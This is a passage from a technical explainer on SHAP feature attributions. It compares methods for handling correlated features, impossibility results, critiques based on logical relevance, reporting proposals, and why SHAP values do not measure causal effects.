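No method that satisfies efficiency can both run the model only on realistic inputs and always give unused features zero. With the two perfect sensors, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every realistic input, so a method that runs them only on such inputs must explain them identically. If unused features always received zero, $x_2$ would get zero for the first model and $x_1$ would get zero for the second. Because the explanations are identical, both features would then get zero for both models, but efficiency requires the values at (1, 1) to add up to 1.

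### Weighting outputs by density

In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) wanted explanations that nobody can manipulate by changing the model only where data are rare. Marginal SHAP is easy to manipulate this way, and they show that conditional SHAP is vulnerable too, even when calculated exactly. If the known values are rare, every case that shares them is also rare, so a change confined to rare cases can alter the whole conditional average.

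Their remedy multiplies the model's output by the density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a baseline case. Another version averages this over many baselines. An impossible input has a density of zero, so the model's output there has no effect.

The robustness guarantee follows from the form of $v(S)$, which is the product $f p$ or an average of such products. If two models satisfy $|f_1 - f_2|\,p \le \delta$ at every input, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every coalition. This condition allows large differences between the models only where the density $p$ is tiny.

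Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that these values explain the product of the model $f$ and the data density $p$, not $f$ alone. For example, if a model returns 1 for everyone, the features still receive nonzero values because the density varies. In the paper's own example, two independent standard normal features enter the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. Density weighting ranked $x_2$ first at all 500 test points, although the model uses only $x_1$.

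### Discarding implausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide which inputs to keep. Their method, ManifoldShap, pastes values together as marginal SHAP does, discards every hybrid outside a plausible region $Z$, and averages the model's output over the rest:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr].$$

The general definition also allows draws that follow a causal graph.

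For a person two metres tall, ManifoldShap would drop a pasted weight of 35 kilograms but keep the plausible weights in the proportions they have in the whole population. Conditional SHAP would also shift those proportions towards heavier people.

The region can consist of all points whose density exceeds a threshold. Because densities have no natural scale, Taufiq and colleagues set the threshold by the share of data the region should contain. For a region with 99 percent of the data, one estimates the density of held-out cases and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of them fall below it. Kernel density estimation, which smooths the data points into a continuous density, works for a few features but needs far too much data when there are many. A variational autoencoder can then supply an approximate density. One can also train a classifier to distinguish real cases from copies with randomly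 altered features.

In the two-feature example, $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.6, the region is an ellipse along the diagonal. At $x = (0.5, -1)$, its size determines where the result falls between marginal and conditional SHAP:

| Method | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.75 | −1 |
| ManifoldShap, 99% of the data | 0.84 | −1.09 |
| ManifoldShap, 90% of the data | 1.01 | −1.26 |
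| Conditional SHAP | 1.35 | −1.6 |

For example, if only $x_2 = -1$ is known, $x_1$ can range from −2.12 to 0.92 within the 90 percent region. Restricting $x_1$ to this range lowers its average from 0 to −0.27, while conditional SHAP would use an average of −0.6.

ManifoldShap keeps additivity and a form of efficiency in which the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within the region. It does not always satisfy the dummy axiom, which requires an unused feature to get zero. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the axiom holds if the region is a box, meaning that each feature has its own permitted range. But a box cannot exclude unusual combinations of individually ordinary values, which is the purpose of the region. If the model in the example returned only $x_1$, ManifoldShap with the 90 percent ellipse would give the unused $x_2$ a value of −0.14, compared with −0.3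 under conditional SHAP.

Taufiq and colleagues defend this credit because they consider a value of zero misleading for a feature that helps define the region. A second model could return $f$ inside the region and zero outside it. That model would agree with $f$ on every plausible input, yet depend on every such feature. This is close to the argument for conditional SHAP.

Taufiq and colleagues' robustness guarantee is stronger than that of Yeh and colleagues for changes to the model outside the region. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most $\delta$ for every $S$, however much the models differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other way of drawing inputs with this guarantee is closer to marginal SHAP's in total variation distance.

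### Tests of ManifoldShap

In a test by Taufiq and colleagues, the outcome equals $x_1$, and an irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. They explained 500 predictions of a perfect model, which does not use $x_2$. Marginal SHAP never ranked $x_2$ as the most important feature, but ManifoldShap did so for 4 percent of the points, density weighting for about 20 percent and conditional SHAP for over 30 percent.

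They then added $5x_2$ to the model's output outside a region with 99.9 percent of the data, which left its test error at zero. The share rose to more than half for marginal SHAP but only to about 10 percent for ManifoldShap, the lowest of the four. The robustness guarantee implies that ManifoldShap's share would not have risen at all if the method had used exactly the region where the model was unchanged. The increase suggests that some inputs from outside that region passed its filter.

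A more practical test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants. To hide its bias from SHAP, the classifier followed a known technique: it used only race for plausible inputs and only two added columns for all others. Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and density weighting all ranked an added column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an added column first. However, ManifoldShap and the classifier used the same definition of a plausible input, whereas an auditor would have to guess where the classifier switches to the added columns. Conditional SHAP's failure also follows partly from its definition, because it credits features that are informative about the prediction, and the added columns were noisy copies of race.

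The filter is fairly robust to errors in the density estimate. With 50 features that all had correlations of 0.9 with each other, ManifoldShap ranked the one relevant feature first for 79 to 81 percent of points, whether it used a poor density estimate or the true density. Density weighting did so for 10 to 18 percent. With 500 such features, ManifoldShap still ranked the relevant feature first for over 80 percent of points, while marginal SHAP did so for fewer than 10 percent.

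ManifoldShap has little advantage over conditional SHAP when the correlation is extreme. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, the unused $x_2$ is 1, and the region holds 99 percent of the data. With a correlation of 0.6, ManifoldShap gives $x_2$ a value of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for conditional SHAP. With a correlation of 0.99, the region is so thin that $x_1$ must lie between 0.59 and 1.39. Because $x_2$ then almost determines $x_1$, it receives 0.47, close to the conditional value of 0.495. Taufiq and colleagues found the same in a simulation, where the two methods' values for the unused feature had nearly the same distribution at a correlation of 0.99. ManifoldShap is therefore least effective at limiting the credit given to unused features when pasted inputs are most unrealistic.

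Shrinking the region has a similar effect. In a simulation where $x_2$ followed a sine wave of $x_1$, the unused feature's SHAP values were centred on zero when the region held at least 85 percent of the data, but not when it held 80 percent.

### Enforcing exact dependencies

A plausible region works poorly when continuous features depend on each other exactly, because randomly pasted values almost never satisfy the dependency. ManifoldShap therefore needs a region with some width, which for the two perfect sensors includes readings that disagree slightly.

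*RelShap*, from August 2026, instead uses exact rules between columns, which it takes from the design of the underlying database or finds by searching the data. In its main example, a lender rejects a 35-year-old applicant, and the table contains both age and a "life stage" determined by age. Marginal SHAP ranks life stage first, with a value of 0.23, partly because it pairs the age of 35 with the life stage "older". When the rule is enforced, life stage receives zero and age ranks first.

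The paper derives the effect for a linear model $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$. The feature $x_1$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. Their averages are 4.5 and 2.5. Knowing $x_1$ fixes $x_2$, but if only $x_2$ is known, the derivation draws $x_1$ marginally. The results are

$$\phi_1 = \alpha(x_1 - 4.5) + \frac{\beta}{2}(x_2 - 2.5), \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\beta}{2}(x_2 - 2.5).$$

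In the derivation, if the model ignores $x_2$, then $\beta = 0$ and $x_2$ gets zero, but the marginal draw can combine $x_2 = 4$ with $x_1 = 1$, which is impossible. The paper's formal definition admits only inputs that satisfy every rule, so $x_2 = 4$ leaves only 7 and 8 as possible values of $x_1$. However, this definition can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. For the model that outputs $x_1$, the values at (8, 4) change from (3.5, 0) to (2, 1.5).

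In a controlled test, the model predicted approval for applicants over 50 and added an error term whenever age and life stage contradicted each other. These contradictions occurred in 31.8 percent of coalitions with marginal SHAP, 5.1 percent with ManifoldShap, 4.8 percent with conditional SHAP and none with *RelShap*. Only *RelShap* consistently ranked age first regardless of the size of the error term. The absence of violations is consistent with *RelShap*'s definition but not with its derivation. The test also suits *RelShap* unusually well, because the error term appears only when an input breaks the one rule that *RelShap* enforces.

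Violations are common in ordinary tables too. On average across datasets, standard SHAP estimators broke at least one known dependency in roughly 64 to 74 percent of coalitions. The rate ranged from about 5 percent for a small table of university students to almost 100 percent for a table of suppliers.

The search for rules treats one column as determining another if each value of the first occurs with only one value of the second. A column in which no value repeats, such as exact income, therefore appears to determine every other column. The paper warns that small datasets can produce spurious rules and asks users to inspect them. By default, the search ignores dependencies that have exceptions. The two-feature example has no exact rule, so *RelShap* returns the marginal values, and it would do so even at a correlation of 0.99.

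### Filling in expected values

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates conditional SHAP, although it looks like a correction to marginal SHAP. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features and replaces each unknown feature with its expected value given the known ones. A linear model's expected output depends only on these expected values, so the two-feature example would again give (1.35, −1.6). For other models, the output at the expected values generally differs from the expected output.

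The filled-in cases can also be impossible. For example, one of the test datasets has a yes/no feature for whether patients have chest pain during exercise. Its expected value might be 0.3, which no patient can have.

Corr-SHAP also samples coalitions of strongly correlated features less often, then reweights the results to correct for this. The sampling can reduce the number of coalitions needed, but it does not change the attributions the method converges to.

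El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP with boosted trees on data about diabetes and heart disease and on two synthetic datasets. One synthetic dataset has 1,000 cases and ten features, and the first four features form a chain with correlations of about 0.99. The outcome depends only on the sign of $x_1$. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly across all four features, while the SHAP library's tree method concentrated it on one or two. They treat the even spread as correct because the four features share the same information. But three of them play no part in the outcome, so anyone who wants unused features to get zero would consider this a failure.

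The effect was milder in the diabetes data, which covers 768 patients. Glucose, age and body mass index stayed at the top of the ranking, and insulin, which is correlated with glucose, gained credit. El Hamdi and colleagues conclude that their rankings are more stable and accurate, but their evidence is a comparison of how the methods distribute credit. They do not report how much the rankings vary between runs or how far their values are from exact conditional SHAP values.

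### Treating correlated features as one player

Grouping correlated features into one player is simpler than any of these methods. Marginal SHAP then takes the whole group either from the instance or from one background row, so the values within a group are always consistent with each other. For all three sensor models, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$, the pair receives a value of 1 at (1, 1). If the groups are independent of each other, no contradictory inputs remain. Otherwise, marginal SHAP can still combine inconsistent values from different groups.

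Analysts have to form the groups before the calculation. Adding up individual SHAP values afterwards does not remove the effect of unrealistic inputs. Suppose the two sensors are joined by an independent feature $x_3$, and every feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model

$$f(x) = x_3\,\bigl(1 + 3(x_1 - x_2)^2\bigr)$$

returns $x_3$ for every real case, because the sensors always agree. At (1, 1, 1), grouping gives 0 to the sensors and 1 to $x_3$. The individual marginal SHAP values add up to −2 for the sensors and give 3 to $x_3$, because they include inputs on which the sensors disagree.

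If race and postcode form one group, an analyst cannot tell from the group's value whether the model uses race. The analyst could divide that value between the two features, but would again have to choose between marginal and conditional draws.

The choice of groups can change the results even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features with mean 0, and all three equal 1 in the prediction being explained. The expected output is 0 until all three are known, so each feature receives 1/3. If two of them are grouped, the group and the remaining feature each receive 1/2. The pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/2 although the model and the data are the same. In a purely additive model, grouping does not change the totals.

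Correlations also rarely show clearly where one group of features should end and the next begin. When features form a chain in which each is closely related only to the next, small groups leave strong correlations between features in different groups, while a single large group loses most of the detail in the explanation.

### Unused features and impossible inputs

The methods differ in which of the two aims they give up:

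| Method | Does an unused but correlated feature get zero? | Can impossible inputs affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Density weighting | No | No, if the density is correct |
| ManifoldShap | Not in general | Yes, if the region admits them |
| *RelShap*, as defined | Not in general | Only if they break no listed rule |
| *RelShap*, as derived for two features | Yes | Yes |
| Corr-SHAP | No | Yes, such as fractions for yes/no features |
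| Grouping | Only if it is outside the groups of used features | Yes, if the groups depend on each other |

Grouping is the easiest of these methods to check because it needs no density estimate and readers can see the groups. It suits features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus. ManifoldShap can help when the question is about one feature in a group, as in an audit of whether a model uses race, provided the correlations are moderate and the auditor reports how the values change with the size of the region.

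## What a SHAP value says about the model

Marginal SHAP, unlike conditional SHAP, gives zero to any feature the model ignores. A nonzero marginal SHAP value therefore proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs, possibly unrealistic ones. In this limited sense, marginal SHAP measures how a model relies on its features. A value of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature, although many readers assume it does.

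### Zero values for features the model uses

Suppose a linear model gives a feature a coefficient of 10. The SHAP value is 10 times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so it is zero when the feature is at its mean. Raising the feature by one would still raise the prediction by 10.

Interactions can also give a feature a SHAP value of zero even though the model uses it. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$, the features are independent with mean 0, and the point being explained is (1, 0). The average prediction is 0. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the expected output is 1 × 0 = 0, and if only $x_2 = 0$ is known, the output is 0 whatever $x_1$ is. The full prediction is also 0. Every coalition has the same value, so both SHAP values are zero, yet raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

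In both examples, the SHAP values of other cases would reveal that the model uses the feature, but a single explanation does not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical study that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain rules for admitting patients to cancer trials had no effect on the survival results.

### Interactions and the additivity axiom

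Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies $d$ independent features with mean 0, SHAP always divides the output equally among them, as it did for $A \cdot B$. Each feature receives $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. At the point (10, 0.1), for example, the model $x_1x_2$ returns 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although raising $x_1$ by one would add only 0.1 to the output and raising $x_2$ by one would add 10.

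Kumar and colleagues connect SHAP's limitations with products to the additivity axiom, which concerns the sum of two games. They do not consider such a sum especially meaningful, and cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives zero to features that add nothing and divides the gap between the prediction and the average prediction equally among the rest. For a linear model, that rule would give the same share to every feature that is not at its mean, whatever its coefficient. Additivity rules this out and so makes SHAP informative about linear models. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP is as uninformative about products as the equal split would be about linear models.

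The example is sound, but its equal split follows from symmetry and efficiency alone, without additivity, because both features add the same amount to every coalition. The difficulty is that SHAP must divide a joint effect into one number per feature.

### Shares and slopes

As a share of the gap from the average prediction, a SHAP value does not show how the prediction would respond to a change in the feature. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model of one feature,

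$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets a score of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. Because the value is positive and $x$ is above average, this person might try to raise the score by raising $x$ further. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, so any change would lower it. At $x \approx -0.41$, on the other hand, the prediction equals the average and the SHAP value is zero, although the score there rises by about 2.8 per unit of $x$.

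With several features, a SHAP value is generally not the answer to a what-if question either, such as how the prediction would change if one feature took values from the background data while the others stayed the same. That change corresponds to the feature's marginal contribution when it joins last, which gets only $1/d$ of the weight in a model with $d$ features. With ten features, the other 90 percent goes to comparisons in which at least one other feature is also unknown. In a linear model all these contributions are equal, so the SHAP value is the answer to this question.

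### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how much a user can learn from attributions alone about a model's behaviour near a particular case. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete (the same property as efficiency) and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the attribution it would receive if its own function were the whole model.

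Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case being explained. The theorems do not directly cover conditional SHAP, because it is not linear in this sense when features are dependent. For example, for the model $1.5x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.6, it gives $x_1$ a value of 1.35 at (0.5, −1), while linearity requires 0.75.

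For a model that uses only one feature, the two properties fix that feature's attribution at $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. The second term depends on the model's outputs everywhere, so a change far from $x$ can alter the attribution and leave the model's behaviour near $x$ untouched. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider three models at $x = 0$:

| Model | Near 0, the output | Average output | SHAP value at 0 |
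|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | rises | 0 | 0 |
| $-x$ | falls | 0 | 0 |
| $x$ up to 0.2, then falling by 5.25 per unit | rises | −1 | 1 |

The first two models have the same SHAP value but respond to the feature in opposite ways. The first and third are identical up to 0.2 but have different SHAP values.

The general result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and the background data include at least one point outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

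Bilodeau and colleagues then set up a test. A user sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing the first description, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the same for the second description. The main theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

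$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so no rule based on the attributions alone can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem applies both to whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and to whether the output responds to the feature at all.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that SHAP is no better than random guessing for the models people train in practice. It also does not compare attribution methods with one another, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that such methods will inevitably disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for the simple models $ax^n - x$, where the coefficient $a$ is normally distributed. At $x = 1$, with a baseline for which the average of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution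 and the slope have different signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

To see what happens in practice, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the features with the largest effects. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, did much better on some of the tables but were also close to guessing on images.

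SHAP did poorly on direction partly because of how its values were used in the test. A SHAP value above some threshold was taken to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. For a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, this rule would also do no better than chance, because the sign of $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$ depends as much on which side of the mean a person is on as on the coefficient. A user who knew the mean could recover the coefficient by dividing the SHAP value by $x_i - E[X_i]$. But people often read the sign of a SHAP value as a direction, and the experiment shows that this can work very badly.

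Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, for example, one can try $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ and check whether the output changes. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, this procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

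$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations have a 92 percent chance of detecting the change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes about 20,000 evaluations.

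*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes their results as purely negative, which overlooks this proposal. The paper adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups of features avoid the problem.

### Logically irrelevant features

Another line of criticism compares SHAP with a definition of relevance from formal logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case being explained guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

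Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example in which SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A regression tree has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the prediction is 1. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average prediction is 0.75. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected output is 1, and if only $x_2$ is known, it is (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25.

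$x_1$ raises the value by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is zero. $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, therefore receives the entire gap. Correlation does not cause this, because the features are independent and every combination of values can occur.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features for inputs where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. They found at least one such input for 62 percent of the functions. For 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all. In one of their decision trees, the irrelevant feature had a SHAP value of 0.172 and the three relevant ones had −0.120 each.

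These percentages count a function if the problem occurs at any of its 16 inputs. Across all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10 percent of cases and ranked first in 0.16 percent. These figures cover all possible functions, so they are also a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in trained models. The problem can also occur when features are not yes/no. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model of two features in which the relevant feature gets a SHAP value of zero and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

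*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. It argues that a measure of importance should not give zero to a crucial feature and the largest value to one that plays no part in explaining the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang add that early advocates of Shapley explanations promised that features with no influence on the prediction would have a contribution of zero.

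The reply is mathematically correct. In the regression tree, $x_2$ makes no difference when $x_1$ is 1. But SHAP compares the prediction with an average that includes cases where $x_1$ is 0, and in those cases $x_2$ changes the output by 2. The dummy axiom does not apply because the tree uses $x_2$. The example is still a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a list of the features that determined a particular prediction.

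Logical relevance also depends on a choice when the output is a number, because someone has to decide how large a change counts. If changes of up to 0.5 do not count, fixing $x_2 = 1$ is sufficient too, because the output can then only be 1 or 1.5, and $x_2$ becomes relevant. (*Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets the tolerance at exactly 0.5 but treats the change from 1 to 1.5 as a real difference.)

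### Repairs through other value functions

The same researchers later proposed keeping the Shapley formula and replacing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the usual choice of value function. The main replacement is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the regression tree, this gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. But the new values are hard to compute, even for some types of classifier whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed quickly and exactly.

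They also tried a change that needs less computation, which is to run the SHAP library on a function that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error, because the new function is a yes/no classifier, the type for which Marques-Silva and Huang first found the problem.

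For larger models, the tool nuSHAP estimates the values based on sufficient sets. It can check whether a set is sufficient using a sample of data instead of every possible input. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings of the top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings. The average score ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' rankings have essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement on the iris data. The comparison also doesn't measure which ranking is more useful.

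The repaired values lose information that SHAP provides. They add up to 1 and are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For the model $1.5x_1 + x_2$ with normally distributed features, knowing one feature does not determine the output, even approximately. Only the two together are sufficient, so each receives 1/2 in every case, whatever the coefficients. If nuSHAP uses the training data as its sample and a feature's values never repeat, that feature appears sufficient by itself, even if the model does not use it. The repairs suit classifiers with a few discrete features much better than models with continuous ones.

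### Telling readers what an explanation supports

Two proposals from 2026 leave the SHAP values as they are and add information about them. Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions:

1. the model and the exact output it explains, such as a probability or log-odds
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping
3. the baseline or background data
4. the value function
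5. how the method chooses coalitions
6. which axioms it satisfies
7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised
9. a measure of how faithful or stable the attributions are
10. known problems that apply to the setting

They fill in the list for a boosted-tree credit-risk model with 14 features. The entries include the marginal value function, 1,000 background rows, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For the seventh item, they write that the computation is exact, with no sampling error. It is exact only for those 1,000 rows, since another sample would give somewhat different SHAP values.

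The checklist makes a result reproducible and lets an expert see which quantity a study computed, but a loan officer could not tell from it whether a positive value for income means that a higher income raises the predicted risk. For such readers, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports.

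Its example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values. If age has a SHAP value of zero for a 53-year-old, the doctor might also conclude that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher at 53. And if a plot of many patients' SHAP values rises with age, the doctor might assume that predicted risk does too.

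The first assumption fails if the model's output varies sharply between similar patients. The other two are safe only if the model is additive, meaning a sum of functions of single features. In other models, a change in age also changes the SHAP values of other features. For the product $x_1x_2$ of independent features with mean 0, if $x_1$ changes, half of the resulting change in the output appears in the SHAP value of $x_2$. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but the patient's own predicted risk falls with age.

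An explanation card for SHAP shows the 50 patients most similar to the one whose prediction is being explained. For each feature, it plots these patients' SHAP values and a curve fitted to them. An envelope around the curve shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the feature is varied for each patient and the model is run again. The doctor can read the curve as the feature's approximate effect on the prediction if the envelope is narrow, but the card includes a warning against this if it is wide.

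The paper supports this with a theorem. Suppose that, among the similar patients, the variance in each SHAP value not explained by its own feature is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Then an additive model approximates the original one for these patients with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the error is at most 0.01.

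The paper suggests that such cards could help providers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products.

Much of a card's practical value comes from rerunning the model with changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and less comes from the SHAP values. But each rerun changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, so it can also create an unrealistic patient when features are correlated. A wide envelope may then reflect the model's behaviour on combinations of features that don't occur in real patients.

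## Why SHAP values do not measure real-world effects

Rerunning a model with changed inputs shows how its prediction would change, but not whether the outcome would change if someone changed those things in the world. A model may correctly predict more kidney disease for patients who take insulin, but taking them off insulin would not protect their kidneys. Doctors, managers and governments usually consult an explanation because they want to change something, so treating a SHAP value as a real-world effect is probably the most consequential way to misread it.

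### Three different questions

People use SHAP to find out which features a model used, which features help predict the outcome, and which features would change the outcome if someone altered them. Marginal SHAP addresses the first question, conditional SHAP addresses the second if the model is accurate, and neither addresses the third. Janzing and colleagues justify marginal SHAP as the result of an intervention, but that intervention changes only the numbers entered into the model. Similarly, the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues measured how far a model's predicted risk fell, not whether borrowers became more likely to repay.

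A small example shows why no choice of value function can close this gap. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and a model predicts $y$ from $x$ alone. The best prediction is $0.6x$, so at $x = 1$ the SHAP value is 0.6 under either value function. Three different worlds could have produced these data:

| What causes the correlation | SHAP value at $x = 1$ | Effect on $y$ of raising $x$ from 0 to 1 |
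|---|---|---|
| $x$ influences $y$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $y$ influences $x$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Something else influences both | 0.6 | 0 |

SHAP uses only the data and the model, which are the same in all three worlds, so distinguishing the worlds requires an experiment or outside knowledge. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

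With several features, the causal relations among them also matter. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority, where education also raises seniority. When only education is known, marginal SHAP samples seniority as if education had no effect on it. Conditional SHAP adjusts seniority to match education, but it also adjusts age, which education does not affect.

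### A simulated subscription business

The true effects are usually unknown in real data, so Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated a company whose customers decide whether to renew a subscription. Their article, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, is part of the SHAP library's documentation, and one of its co-authors is Scott Lundberg, the first author of the original SHAP paper.

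The simulation generates ten variables for each of 10,000 customers. The right-hand column shows what each variable adds directly to the log-odds of renewal, worked out from the coefficients in the published code:

| Variable | How the simulation generates it | Direct effect on the log-odds of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Product need (hidden) | Random, slightly higher after more sales calls | +1.26 per unit |
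| Bugs faced (hidden) | Random, more with heavier use | −0.0175 per bug |
| Bugs reported | The share of bugs faced that a customer reports, which rises with product need | None |
| Discount | Partly random, larger for customers with low product need | +0.035 per 10 percentage points |
| Monthly usage | Share of days active, higher with product need | +0.56 from never to always |
| Last upgrade | Random, 0 to 20 units of time ago | +2.8 just after an upgrade, +0.13 at the end |
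| Ad spend | Rises with monthly usage, with extra spending just after an upgrade | None |
| Sales calls | Random, 0 to 4 | +0.035 per call |
| Interactions | Sales calls plus occasional other contacts | +0.105 each |
| Economy | Random index from 0 to 1 | +0.7 from worst to best |

These relations form a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Product need, for example, has arrows to discount, monthly usage, bugs reported and renewal. Neither ad spend nor bugs reported has an arrow to renewal.

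The company records eight of the variables but cannot observe product need or the number of bugs a customer faced. Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on those eight, using many trees that were each at most two splits deep, and stopped training when predictions for held-out customers no longer improved. They then calculated SHAP values for all customers and plotted them against each feature.

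To find the true effects, they reran the simulation with one feature set to a chosen value for everyone, let any variables that depend on it adjust, and recorded the share of customers who renewed. Repeating this for up to 20 values of each feature gave a curve, which they converted to log-odds and drew over the SHAP values:

| Feature | As the feature increases, its SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
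|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rise | None |
| Discount | Fall | Slightly positive |
| Ad spend | Rise | None |
| Sales calls | Rise too little | Positive |
| Economy | Rise | Positive, and about the same size |

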